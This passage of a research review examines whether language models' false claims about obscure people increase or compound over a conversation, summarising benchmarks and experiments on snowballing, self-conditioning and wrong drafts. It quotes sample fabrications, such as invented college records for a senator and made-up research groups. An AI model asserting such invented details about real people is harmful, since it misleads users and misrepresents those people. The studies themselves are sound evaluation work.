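Once a chatbot has written three paragraphs about Velling, the repetition of her name could lead the model to process it as a familiar one. The model might then stop declining questions about her, making further inventions more likely. This is possible in principle because a model can use all the earlier text when it processes a later mention of a name.

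No published study appears to have compared a model's handling of the same name in the first and fifth messages of a chat. Ferrando and colleagues and Che and Li measured their features only in single questions. In the closest experiment, a small one, Li and Shi added a clause to prompts about 11 people, naming the product or project each was known for. Recognition of the person didn't improve, with an average change of −0.01.

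This shows that mentioning something about a person doesn't help a model recall more true facts about them, but it leaves open whether the mention makes the model more likely to answer. A model that began inventing details because the name now seemed familiar would score zero for recognition, and so would one that replied "unknown". To distinguish the two, researchers would have to count refusals, or measure the familiarity signal directly, after several turns about someone who didn't appear in the model's training data.

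### Which questions invite an answer

The same model may invent an answer to one question about an unknown person and decline another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, suggest that this depends partly on how the model stores the kind of fact involved. For some relations, such as the one between a landmark and its country, a single formula works for nearly every case. It takes the list of numbers that represents the landmark, *s*, and computes

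*ô* = *Ws* + *b*,

where *W* and *b* are the same for all landmarks. The result, *ô*, is close to the model's representation of the right country. Lu and colleagues call such a relation linear. Their score for linearity is the amount by which the formula improves the match with the right answer, on examples they held back when fitting it. The country of a landmark scored 0.94 and the chief executive of a company 0.62.

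A formula like this will produce something for any input, including a landmark that doesn't exist. To test whether that leads to invention, the researchers wrote 200 questions about made-up subjects for each of 15 relations and put them to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One model, for example, placed the nonexistent Tedoso Hall in the United States. The models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The pattern also held in a model with 123 billion parameters, with a correlation of 0.58.

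Made-up subjects are a reasonable stand-in for obscure real ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that models treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones, although *HalluHard* reports a difference between obscure and invented items.

Lu and colleagues also looked at wrong answers about real subjects. For linear relations, the wrong answers were usually real things of the right type, such as another country. For less linear relations, the models more often made up something that didn't exist. Asked for the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, one model gave a fabricated name with the right surname. If facts about people's lives follow the same pattern, a chatbot would be more likely to make up an answer about Velling's home country than about her father, but a father it made up would be more likely not to exist.

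The evidence is only a correlation across 15 relations, and there is a simpler explanation for part of it. A country is easier to guess than a chief executive because there are only about 200 countries and far more possible chief executives. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped predict invention after they allowed for how concentrated the possible answers were, but they couldn't fully separate the effects of linearity and concentration.

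### What happens when the request is for a whole life

A model asked for a biography can choose which facts to include, so it could in theory include only the ones it has. For *MonperrusBench* (2026), the software engineering researcher Martin Monperrus sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements in each reply. Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no false statements, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro four, Grok 4 nine, and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b at least ten.

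Most of the false statements gave the right type of detail but got it wrong. Five models gave his research group five different names, all fabricated. Several dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008. Others credited him with awards he never won or software that other people wrote.

The shortest reply had no errors, and the longest, about eight times its length, had the most. Two replies don't establish a trend, and length alone had only a modest effect on accuracy in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Monperrus also counted total errors rather than errors per claim, so a model could do well just by writing little. He collected one reply from each model about one person, so a second attempt might have changed the ranking. Even so, the test shows that models don't inevitably invent details about a little-known person, though some recent ones still do.

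*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two real scientists. The models made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, which suggests they weren't simply picking the more famous name. A GPT model at its "high" setting was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time otherwise. Weighted by how often each kind of question came up, the overall error rate was about 10% for that model, 24% for a Claude model at its "low" setting and 37% for a DeepSeek model at "low". Errors were also less common when at least one of the two scientists was very famous. These rates aren't comparable with the PersonQA figures, because choosing between two names is a different task from answering an open question.

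Invention becomes far more common when the task calls for details that the model hasn't been given. In 2025, Heather Renze, an American author, used ChatGPT to draft a book of 366 short first-person entries about her own life, one for each day of the year. The documented instructions included a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her memoirs or other records. Before publication, she had every entry checked against those records, and she reports the results in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026).

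Only 12 of the 366 entries described a scene that the records confirmed. In 227, the setting or the people were real but the scene appeared invented. In another 108, the checker found no connection to the records, and the records contradicted the remaining 19. The commonly quoted failure rate of 96.7% includes many scenes that nobody has shown to be false, since a real event may leave no record. A language model did most of the checking. Two other raters reviewed a sample of 60 entries and supported the overall result, but they often disagreed about how to categorize the failed ones.

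Renze found that several false themes came up on more than one day, including relatives who don't exist and an accident that never happened. This resembles the repetition of a false claim in a long chat, but the surviving records don't show the order in which ChatGPT wrote the entries or what else was in its context. It may have built on its own earlier entries, or it may have generated the same stock details each time.

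Renze later had current models write some of the same entries again. None of the scenes passed the check with the original instructions, and 83.3% still failed when the context included extracts from her records. The template still required a vivid personal scene every day, and the extracts may not have contained one that suited the day's quotation.

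## Do false claims increase as a conversation goes on?

If a chatbot invents details about Nora Velling only because it knows little about her, its fifth reply should contain about the same share of false claims as its first, provided the questions are equally hard. If each invention makes the next one more likely, the share should rise. Researchers have measured error rates over several replies in law, medicine, finance, programming and trivia, with conflicting results, but not in biography.

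### Three subjects where errors rise and one where they fall

*HalluHard* reports the clearest rise. The benchmark contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answers, a second model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question as the user. It does this twice, so each conversation has three questions and three replies. Except in programming, every question also includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

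For each of the three subjects with citations, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions and checked up to five claims from every reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model. A judge model searched for each cited source and read the full text when necessary. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't fully support the claim. For programming, it judged whole replies and failed any that installed, imported or called something that doesn't exist.

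This test is stricter than a test of truth, because a true statement fails if the model credits it to the wrong paper. The rates in the table, averaged over the three replies, are therefore not shares of false statements. The judge also makes mistakes. It disagreed with two people about the source's content on 12% of the roughly 120 claims they had checked by hand.

| Model | Average (%) | Legal cases (%) | Research papers (%) | Medical guidelines (%) | Programming (%) |
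|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| Kimi-K2-thinking | 80.1 | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.8 | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
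| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |

These models all date from 2025, and newer ones have since surpassed them. Web search halved the average for Opus 4.5 but did not improve GPT-5.2's legal answers. Search was better at removing wrong references than at making models report their sources correctly. On research papers, the share of Opus's claims with a wrong reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but for 29.5% of its claims the source still didn't support what the model wrote.

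In law, research and medicine, the rate tended to climb over the three replies. In programming, it tended to fall.

The researchers attribute the rise to self-conditioning, meaning that a model makes more errors when its own earlier errors are in the context. They often saw the same wrong citation reappear in a later reply. On the research questions, the share of wrong references from the first reply that reappeared later ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Across all seven models in that count, 137 of 1,860 reappeared, or about 7%.

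GPT-5.2's 34 repeated wrong references are weak support for self-conditioning, because they are too few to account for much of a hallucination rate near 80%. The count also has no baseline showing how often the model gives the same wrong references in new conversations, where it has no earlier reply to copy from. It might do so if it learned them in training.

For programming, the researchers' explanation is that the questions start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to one function or bug, which leaves less room for invention.

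Changing questions could also explain the rise in the other subjects. A narrower question about code is often easier, but a narrower question about case law usually requires a rarer fact. One legal conversation opens by asking whether a court would admit a certain witness's testimony, which a model can answer from a general rule of evidence. The model playing the user then has instructions to write a follow-up that is "specific and focused on legal precedents, cases, or principles". To answer that, the tested model may have to name a case and describe it correctly. If later questions are harder in this way, errors will increase even when the first reply has none. Asking the third question on its own in a new conversation would help separate the two explanations, but the published rates all come from full conversations.

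A smaller experiment in *HalluHard* suggests that rarity strongly affects whether models invent answers. It used 350 short questions, some about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, and others with the same wording about artworks and papers the researchers had made up. Models invented answers more often when the item was real but obscure, and declined to answer more often when it was fictitious. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves some trace in the training text, so a guess has a chance of being right, while a made-up title leaves none. If the same pattern holds for people, a chatbot is more likely to invent claims about a real town councillor who is named in a few old minutes than about a fictional one.

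The models also declined to answer much more often on these short questions than when writing long answers. One short follow-up may therefore be safer than a request for a full account.

### The same question with and without a conversation

*KNOWMT-BENCH* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of changing questions by keeping the last question fixed and scoring only the answers to it. It has 801 such questions on medicine, finance and law, each with one to four lead-up questions. A model answers the whole sequence and, separately, the last question on its own. In one sequence, the questions are how vehicle tax in the United Kingdom has changed over the past century, what the current rules are, and finally which two extra documents a driver needs in Northern Ireland. The researchers checked that the lead-up questions don't give the answer away.

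To score an answer, one model splits it into statements and another compares them with a reference answer that people have checked. The share of statements that contradicted the reference rose slightly after a conversation, from 6.9% to 7.1% for GPT-4o, from 9.0% to 10.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 11.0% to 12.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The share of statements that the reference answers supported fell further, for example from 20.7% to 15.7% for DeepSeek-V3. Unsupported statements could still be true, because the reference answers list only the essential facts. Most models wrote longer answers after a conversation, and these included more details that the reference answers don't mention.

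The number of lead-up questions made no consistent difference to accuracy. Asking four didn't reliably lower accuracy more than asking one, which is evidence against the idea that errors build on each other from reply to reply.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to "noise" in the model's own earlier answers. To test this, they replaced the earlier answers of weaker models with GPT-4o's and asked the same final question. The weaker models then gave more accurate final answers with fewer hallucinations. So the quality of the earlier answers matters, but GPT-4o's could have helped because they contained more useful facts about the topic, not because they contained fewer errors. The researchers scored only the final answers, so their results can't show whether conversations with more early errors ended worse.

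The same paper includes one more comparison that bears on this question, in which a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was given relevant documents. The paper's hallucination score combines how much of the answer contradicts the reference with how much of the reference the answer contradicts. Lower scores are better.

| What the model received | Question on its own | Question after a conversation |
|---|---|---|
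| No documents | 3.57 | 3.77 |
| Documents for the last question only | 1.98 | 2.43 |
| Documents for every question | – | 2.14 |

In both of the last two rows, the model had documents for the final question. In the bottom row, it also had them while writing its earlier answers, which presumably made those answers more accurate. Its final answer contained slightly fewer hallucinations, as you would expect if inaccurate earlier answers make later ones worse. But the gap is small and comes from one model. The documents also came from the sources behind the reference answers, so the model had better material than an ordinary web search would have found.

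### Four hundred trivia questions

In *Robustesse des LLM dans les contextes longs, hallucinations et détection sur questions-réponses*, Jara--Mikolajczak, Lavergne and colleagues (2026) found no rise in false claims over much longer conversations. They asked seven open-weight models, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, up to 400 trivia questions in a row and kept every earlier question and answer in the context.

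Each model's error rate stayed about the same from the first question to the last, though rates differed widely between models. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest was wrong 18% of the time and the smallest 76%. The smallest model's error rate was no higher at the end than at the start, even with roughly 300 wrong answers in its context.

Those 400 questions and answers totaled only about 13,000 tokens. In a second experiment, the researchers filled the context with far more trivia and asked the same 100 test questions at each length to keep the difficulty constant. Error rates held steady up to 75,000 tokens. At 100,000, two models with 4 billion parameters made noticeably more errors, while the two largest models did not.

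The researchers also replaced every earlier answer with the correct one. All seven models then made more errors, whereas they should have made fewer if past errors caused new ones. The error rate rose from 18% to 21% for the largest Gemma model and from 50% to 61% for Qwen3-4B.

This doesn't mean that errors in the context help a model. Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues suggest that the correct answers disrupted the models because they didn't match the style, format or knowledge of what the models would have written. The answer key has bare entries such as "walter", for Bruce Willis's real first name, and a model that copies this terse style may do worse for that reason alone. The researchers consider the substitution too drastic to isolate the effect of errors. They propose replacing only the wrong answers, or leaving out the questions that the model got wrong.

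The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's activations. Although they trained it only on questions asked on their own, it worked about as well after hundreds of questions as after one. At least for trivia, these models' internal signs of error don't seem to fade as the context fills up.

### When one question depends on the last answer

False claims rose more in studies where later questions depended more on earlier answers. There was no rise across unrelated trivia questions, where a wrong answer about Bruce Willis's name has no bearing on the next question. There was a small rise in the sequences from Chen and colleagues, where the questions share a topic but the last one makes sense without the earlier answers. The rise was clearest in *HalluHard*, where the model playing the user has instructions to build on what the conversation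 has already covered.

The error rate could rise because the model treats its earlier claim as established and elaborates on it. Follow-up questions about something the model invented also have no true answer. If Velling never resigned over misspent funds, there was no audit, and any specific answer to "What did the audit find?" is false. The only accurate replies are a retraction, a correction or an "I don't know". A model would therefore do worse on these follow-ups even if it were equally willing to answer every question and its earlier errors had no influence on it.

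The same thing can happen in *HalluHard*. If the first reply cites a court case that doesn't exist, the next question may well be about what the court decided. *HalluHard* doesn't report separate rates for such questions.

The experiments also differ in ways other than dependence. The trivia study used fairly small models that gave answers a few words long, which the researchers graded against a fixed key. *HalluHard* used much stronger models that wrote long answers, which were graded on their citations. Any of these differences might contribute to the rise.

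A more direct test would vary only whether the follow-up question depends on the earlier false claim. After a chatbot had told the resignation story, a researcher would ask about the audit in half of the conversations and about Velling's schooling in the other half. For comparison, the researcher would ask the same model both questions in new conversations, using wording that assumes nothing. If the earlier story made only the audit answers worse, dependence would be the likely reason. If it made both worse, the cause would have to be more general, such as familiarity with the name or a habit of answering confidently.

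Real conversations about people are probably more like *HalluHard* than a trivia quiz, because users ask about what the chatbot has just told them. Riehl, for example, asked for the paragraph about Walters only because ChatGPT had named him.

### Chained questions about a life

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) asked questions of this kind using a method they designed to test persona agents. These are chatbots that take on the identity of a particular person, often so that researchers can use them in place of human participants. The method follows a 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked linked questions about the details of someone's life, confronted the person with outside facts, and had them tell the same story more than once.

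The automated version has 50 questions, not counting the checks and repeats. The first ten cover basics such as year of birth, occupation and children. A questioner model then writes 40 more, each based on the agent's earlier replies. For example, if an agent replies that it taught CS 161 at Berkeley, a second model identifies the course as something that a web search can check. The questioner looks it up and asks the agent to confirm that it means the same course. At the end, the agent gets the first ten questions again. A third model looks for contradictions between replies, claims that the web evidence refutes, and repeated questions with different answers.

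Sixty-three people who took the same interview also contradicted themselves, in about 6% of their answers. None of the eight groups of agents did as well as the people overall. The tested Character.ai agents are the most relevant here because they portrayed real public figures. They made more checkable claims than any other group, but their answers to the repeated questions matched only 46% of the time.

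In longer interviews, most groups became slightly less consistent with their own earlier statements, but the score for outside facts showed no such trend. The researchers also tried keeping the whole interview on one topic, such as the agent's job. Some agents stopped giving useful answers. Others improvised details that their profiles didn't contain, then contradicted those details when later questions returned to the same point. This test used only one agent from each group, so the results are only suggestive, but the second pattern resembles what happens when a chatbot elaborates on an invented biography.

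*PICON* leaves out claims about the speaker's own life, even when the agent portrays a public figure. For example, it would check whether a university offers a certain degree but not whether the person holds it. Adapting the method to real biographies would mean reversing this rule, because the test would need to check claims about the person. Researchers would need subjects with good records, and someone would have to check each claim against those records.

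The scoring would also have to change. A persona agent that keeps saying "I don't know" gets a low score because it is useless as a stand-in for a human participant. But when a chatbot is asked about a little-known person, that reply is often the best one available, so a fair test would have to reward it. Contradictions would also count for less, because a chatbot can tell a consistent story that is entirely false.

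The last stage would be the easiest to adapt to questions about real people. Kim, Im and colleagues repeated the basic questions both at the end of the original conversation and in new ones, to see whether the inconsistencies came from the conversation or from the agent itself. Repeating questions about a real person in this way would show which false claims the model makes even in a new conversation and which appear only after a particular chain of replies. The automated interviews cost between $0.54 and $1.59 per agent, so the main expense would be checking the biographies.

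### Errors that go together without causing each other

Even a good test of this kind could produce a misleading result. Suppose a researcher asks a model two questions about each of 100 people. Fifty are famous, and the model gets 5% of questions about them wrong. The other fifty are obscure, and it gets 60% wrong. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that for any one person a wrong first answer has no effect on the second. On average, the results would look like this:

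| | Famous people | Obscure people | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 2.5 | 30 | 32.5 |
| First and second answers wrong | 0.125 | 18 | 18.125 |
| First answer right | 47.5 | 20 | 67.5 |
| First answer right, second wrong | 2.375 | 12 | 14.375 |

The second answer is wrong in 18.125 of 32.5 cases (about 56%) after a wrong first answer, compared with 14.375 of 67.5 cases (about 21%) after a correct one. The first answer doesn't cause this difference, because the example is constructed so that it has no effect on the second. A wrong first answer is mostly a sign that the person is obscure, as are 30 of the 32.5 people whose first answer was wrong.

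The pattern disappears when the researcher looks at each group separately. The second answer is wrong 5% of the time for a famous person and 60% of the time for an obscure one, regardless of the first answer. In practice, nobody can sort people this neatly by how much information a model has about them. Li and Shi found that even among researchers, citation counts are a poor guide to whom models recognise. If the model has much more information about some people in the "obscure" group than others, a weaker pattern will remain.

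Differences in conversation length can produce a similar rise in the error rate. Suppose half of the users who ask about a famous person leave satisfied after the first answer, while everyone who asks about an obscure person stays for a second. The error rate would be 32.5% for first answers and 41.7% for second answers, because obscure people make up more of the second group. *HalluHard* avoids this problem because all its conversations have three questions, but a study of ordinary chat logs could easily have it.

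Earlier mistakes can lead to later ones even when the overall rate stays flat or falls. In the programming conversations, this may have happened while the questions became so much easier that the overall rate still fell.

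## Does one false claim cause the next?

Error rates alone can't show whether one false claim causes another, so some researchers have edited the context to see whether the next answer changes. Most of these experiments use arithmetic, puzzles and exam questions, but the best-known study also includes questions about real people.

### A wrong "yes" and the senator to support it

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether any US senator from New Hampshire had the University of Pennsylvania as an alma mater. The right answer is no, but GPT-4 said yes and named John P. Hale, who did serve as a senator from the state in the mid-1800s. It correctly said that Hale had graduated from Bowdoin College, but falsely added that he had also studied at the University of Pennsylvania's law school. When the researchers asked in a new conversation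 whether Hale's alma mater was the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said no and named Bowdoin.

GPT-4 had the right fact and even included it in its first reply. The law school was the extra detail that the "yes" needed. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern snowballing and looked for it in three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. Within each set, every question had the same right answer, so that a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it:

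- The senator questions paired a state with a college, and the answer was always no.
- The number questions asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes. To support a wrong "no", a model had to make up factors. GPT-4 claimed, for example, that 9677 was 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.
- The flight questions listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one particular city to another. The answer was always no, so a wrong "yes" needed a flight that wasn't on the list.

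GPT-4 began 96% of its replies with "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT began 98% that way. Neither wrote out any reasoning first, so each had to produce that word in a single step. Language models can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and Zhang and colleagues argue from theoretical results that the number and flight questions generally need more. The first word was therefore often wrong. It stayed in the context, and the model then wrote an explanation that fitted it.

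The researchers extracted the supporting claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about it in a new conversation. The table gives GPT-4's results.

| Questions (500 in each set) | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a supporting claim that GPT-4 rejected when asked separately | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators | 435 | 323 | 0 |
| Prime numbers | 374 | 346 | 37 |
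| Flights | 442 | 417 | 21 |

Averaged over the three sets, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Zhang and colleagues added in the 2024 version of the paper, rejected 94%.

In new conversations, GPT-4 repeated about a quarter of its false claims about senators, such as the claim that Willis Smith of North Carolina had attended Dartmouth College. The researchers didn't count these cases as snowballing, because the model made the same mistake without the earlier "yes" in its context.

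The separate question shows that a model could have avoided the false claim, but it doesn't quite prove that the "yes" caused it. Asking about Hale alone removes the "yes" from the context, but it also replaces a search through every senator with an easier question about one man. "Alma mater" is also ambiguous. GPT-4 had said Hale attended the university's law school, and a model that took the term to mean his undergraduate college could answer "Bowdoin" without rejecting that claim.

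### Delaying the answer

The researchers found stronger evidence when they added "Let's think step by step" to each question. The models then usually wrote out some reasoning before answering, and both got all 500 senator questions right. The fabricated college records disappeared along with the wrong "yes" answers. However, the prompt also gave the models more room to work out the answer, so it changed more than when the "yes" or "no" appeared. A cleaner test would keep the original question and force the reply to begin with "No".

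GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes on the other two sets, and 55 of them involved a claim it rejected when asked about it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning could have the same effect as a wrong first word. In one case, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left a city when there were only two, then planned a route using the nonexistent flight.

The step-by-step prompt was also less reliable outside the original tests. It gave mixed results with Llama 2. On harder questions that combined several problems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were wrong more than half the time even with the prompt. One question was which of North Carolina, Minnesota and Florida had ever had a senator who went to Princeton. None of them had, so the question was based on a false assumption.

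Changing how the software picks words made little difference. When Zhang and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that gives less probable words a better chance, GPT-4's average error rate went from 83% to 82%. They also considered beam search, in which the software develops several possible replies at once and keeps the most probable. In principle, this could favor a reply that starts with the right word over one that starts with the wrong word and then needs an implausible explanation. They couldn't test it in 2023 because OpenAI's interface didn't support it, but they report in the 2024 version of their paper that beam search didn't solve the problem.

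All of this happened within single replies, but something similar could happen over several turns. If a user asks whether Nora Velling was ever investigated and the chatbot wrongly says yes, it could then invent details of an investigation to match that answer, both in the same reply and in later ones.

An early false claim may be most likely to cause another when the chatbot has to support it in the next sentence, as with the senators. That would explain why Zhao and colleagues saw so little effect when they slightly altered the opening sentence of a biography.

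### Wrong answers to unrelated questions

False claims could also lead to errors on other subjects. If a conversation contains many wrong answers, a model trained to continue text might produce more of them.

*Research Report*, a corrected write-up of an experiment on GPT-3.5, tests this idea. The experimenter preregistered the study, publishing its design on the forum LessWrong before collecting the data. Each question offered two answers, such as red or blue for the color of apples. The experimenter planted up to ten wrong answers as if the model had given them, then asked a new question.

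One or two wrong answers made little difference to the model's error rate under most of the instructions tested. The rate passed 10% only after at least three wrong answers, then rose by about seven percentage points with each additional one, reaching about 70% after ten. When the instructions told the model to be as correct or incorrect as it had been before, the rate was above 90% after four wrong answers. Telling the model that it was highly intelligent had no significant effect.

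This seems to conflict with the long trivia quizzes that Jara--Mikolajczak and colleagues ran, where even hundreds of a model's own wrong answers didn't raise its error rate. But the planted answers were all absurdly false. A model that recognises "apples are blue" as false could infer that the conversation calls for false answers, as it would from a set of examples. It can't infer this from mistakes it doesn't recognise, and a chatbot that has no information about Velling can't recognise the 2009 resignation as false. This effect is therefore probably weak in conversations about obscure people.

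### Errors in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, with an easy but long task. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no outside knowledge or planning.

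Mistakes accumulate in any long task, even if none of them causes another. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability of getting *t* steps right in a row is

*p*^*t*.

At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below half after 69 steps. The same arithmetic applies to a biography. If each claim about Velling had a 20% chance of being false, regardless of the others, a reply with ten claims would be free of errors only about 11% of the time. With self-conditioning, an error would raise that 20% chance for later claims.

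Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate per step went up. To avoid counting one mistake many times, they marked an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in the main experiment, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

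The longer context alone might have caused this. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. When the history contained no errors, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which must be an effect of length. As the share of errors increased, accuracy on turn 100 fell further. The conversations were all the same length, so the planted errors must have caused the additional decline.

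Larger models were more accurate over many turns, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but did worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from the context, which can include a pattern of frequent mistakes.

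Versions of Qwen3 that write out private reasoning before they answer behaved differently. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two possible reasons. First, these models had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards completing the task and may weaken the tendency to continue patterns in the context. Second, the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The reasoning the researchers read didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

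Gemma models without this training still made more mistakes after a history with more errors, even when prompted to reason step by step. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Removing older turns from the context helped, which is further evidence that those turns contributed to the mistakes.

In a separate analysis, Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on AI agents that had failed at more realistic tasks, such as online shopping and household chores in a simulated home. They judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, looked like self-conditioning. These estimates are subjective, and nobody removed earlier errors from the agents' histories to test whether the agents would have succeeded without them.

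### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning gave much less protection. The study tested 11 reasoning models on eight kinds of task, including competition mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, code and a number puzzle. Each model attempted every problem twice, once with only the problem in the prompt and once with a wrong solution added. In the second version, the instructions told the model to check that solution step by step, judge whether it was correct, and then write a correct one.

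The drafts were real attempts by strong open-weight models, so a model might see its own earlier work or another model's. The researchers used only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A wrong draft typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and in many cases by more. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, fell from 52% to 18% on one mathematics competition. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models, which the researchers tested only on mathematics, never lost more than about 6 points from a single draft and sometimes lost nothing. Each of those mathematics sets had at most 21 problems, and newer models have since overtaken all 11 models tested.

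Wrong drafts also affected the form of the new solutions. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join. The distance between two solutions is the number of changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus, needed to turn one tree into the other.

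Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written without one, even when the researchers removed the line in the instructions that allowed the model to reuse sound ideas. The models were evidently following the draft's approach as well as making more mistakes.

### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that stated several times that the draft's answer was incorrect. If the models were only failing to notice the error, these warnings should have fixed the problem. The table gives the percentage of problems the models solved.

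| Model | Knowledge: no draft | Knowledge: wrong draft | Knowledge: wrong draft with warning | Game of 24: no draft | Game of 24: wrong draft | Game of 24: wrong draft with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.6 | 42.3 | 73.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 62.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.9 | 22.7 | 50.8 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 74.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 67.2 | 32.7 | 80.3 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 74.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | 56.5 | 23.6 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 46.0 | 69.4 |
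| Qwen3-32B | 70.6 | 40.5 | 80.5 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7 | 27.8 | 66.1 | 76.3 | 32.9 | 48.9 |

On the puzzle, the warning helped every model, but none recovered fully. On the knowledge questions, five of the six did better with a wrong draft and a warning than with no draft. Those questions are multiple choice, so learning that one answer is wrong leaves fewer to choose from, which probably explains part of the gain. Questions about someone's life rarely come with a short list of possible answers. On all four mathematics competitions, GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning than without it.

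When a model worked out for itself that the draft was wrong, the benefit also varied. On one mathematics competition, Nemotron-32B solved 93% of problems after correctly rejecting the draft, compared with 84% when it had no draft. GPT-OSS-20B solved 29% after correctly rejecting the draft, compared with 52% without one. These comparisons somewhat overstate the models' performance because they leave out every attempt in which the model failed to spot the error.

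In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own previous answer, right or wrong, and its accuracy gradually declined. When it instead made several independent attempts and the researchers took the most common answer, accuracy rose with the number of attempts. The model could do better, but working from its earlier attempts made it less accurate.

Cheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to clean up the draft before the model used it. In the more effective version, the model made a general plan without seeing the draft, then kept only the draft's steps that fitted the plan. This raised Nemotron-32B's score on the science questions from 49% to 68%, slightly above its score with no draft, but scores for other models and tasks recovered only partly. The second remedy was to train GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch after rejecting a draft. Its score rose from 18% to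 41% on one mathematics competition, still below the 52% it reached with no draft, and by only two points on another. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

### Why reasoning worked better for the running totals

The two studies used different tasks, which could explain the difference in their results. The choice of model probably doesn't explain it, since both studies included reasoning versions of Qwen3. The removal of earlier reasoning probably doesn't either, since Cheng and colleagues also removed the private reasoning from their drafts.

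In the running-total task, a model doesn't need its own earlier answers, because the word list and every word the user has named are still in the context and it can recalculate the total from them. Cheng and colleagues told their models to go through the draft, so the models couldn't ignore it. The drafts were also full solutions with reasoning a model could follow, whereas the earlier answers in the running-total task were single numbers. And a model that can easily add two numbers has less reason to rely on a wrong answer than one struggling with a competition problem.

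A follow-up question such as "What did the audit find?" has more in common with the wrong drafts, because the model has to consider its earlier claim to answer it, and that claim suggests a story to continue. Private reasoning could still help, for example if the model uses it to check whether it has any reason to believe the audit took place. The results for Qwen3 on running totals don't show that it would.

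Sinha and colleagues put the errors in the model's own messages, while Cheng and colleagues put them in the user's prompt. Errors in either place misled the models, so the false claim doesn't have to be the model's own. Neither study tested for an additional commitment effect.

### From puzzles to people

These experiments show that false text in the context can cause further errors. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in biographies, which differ from the experiments in ways that could make such errors either more or less common.

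The arithmetic experiments may understate the problem for biography, because a model can elaborate on an invented resignation but not on a wrong total.

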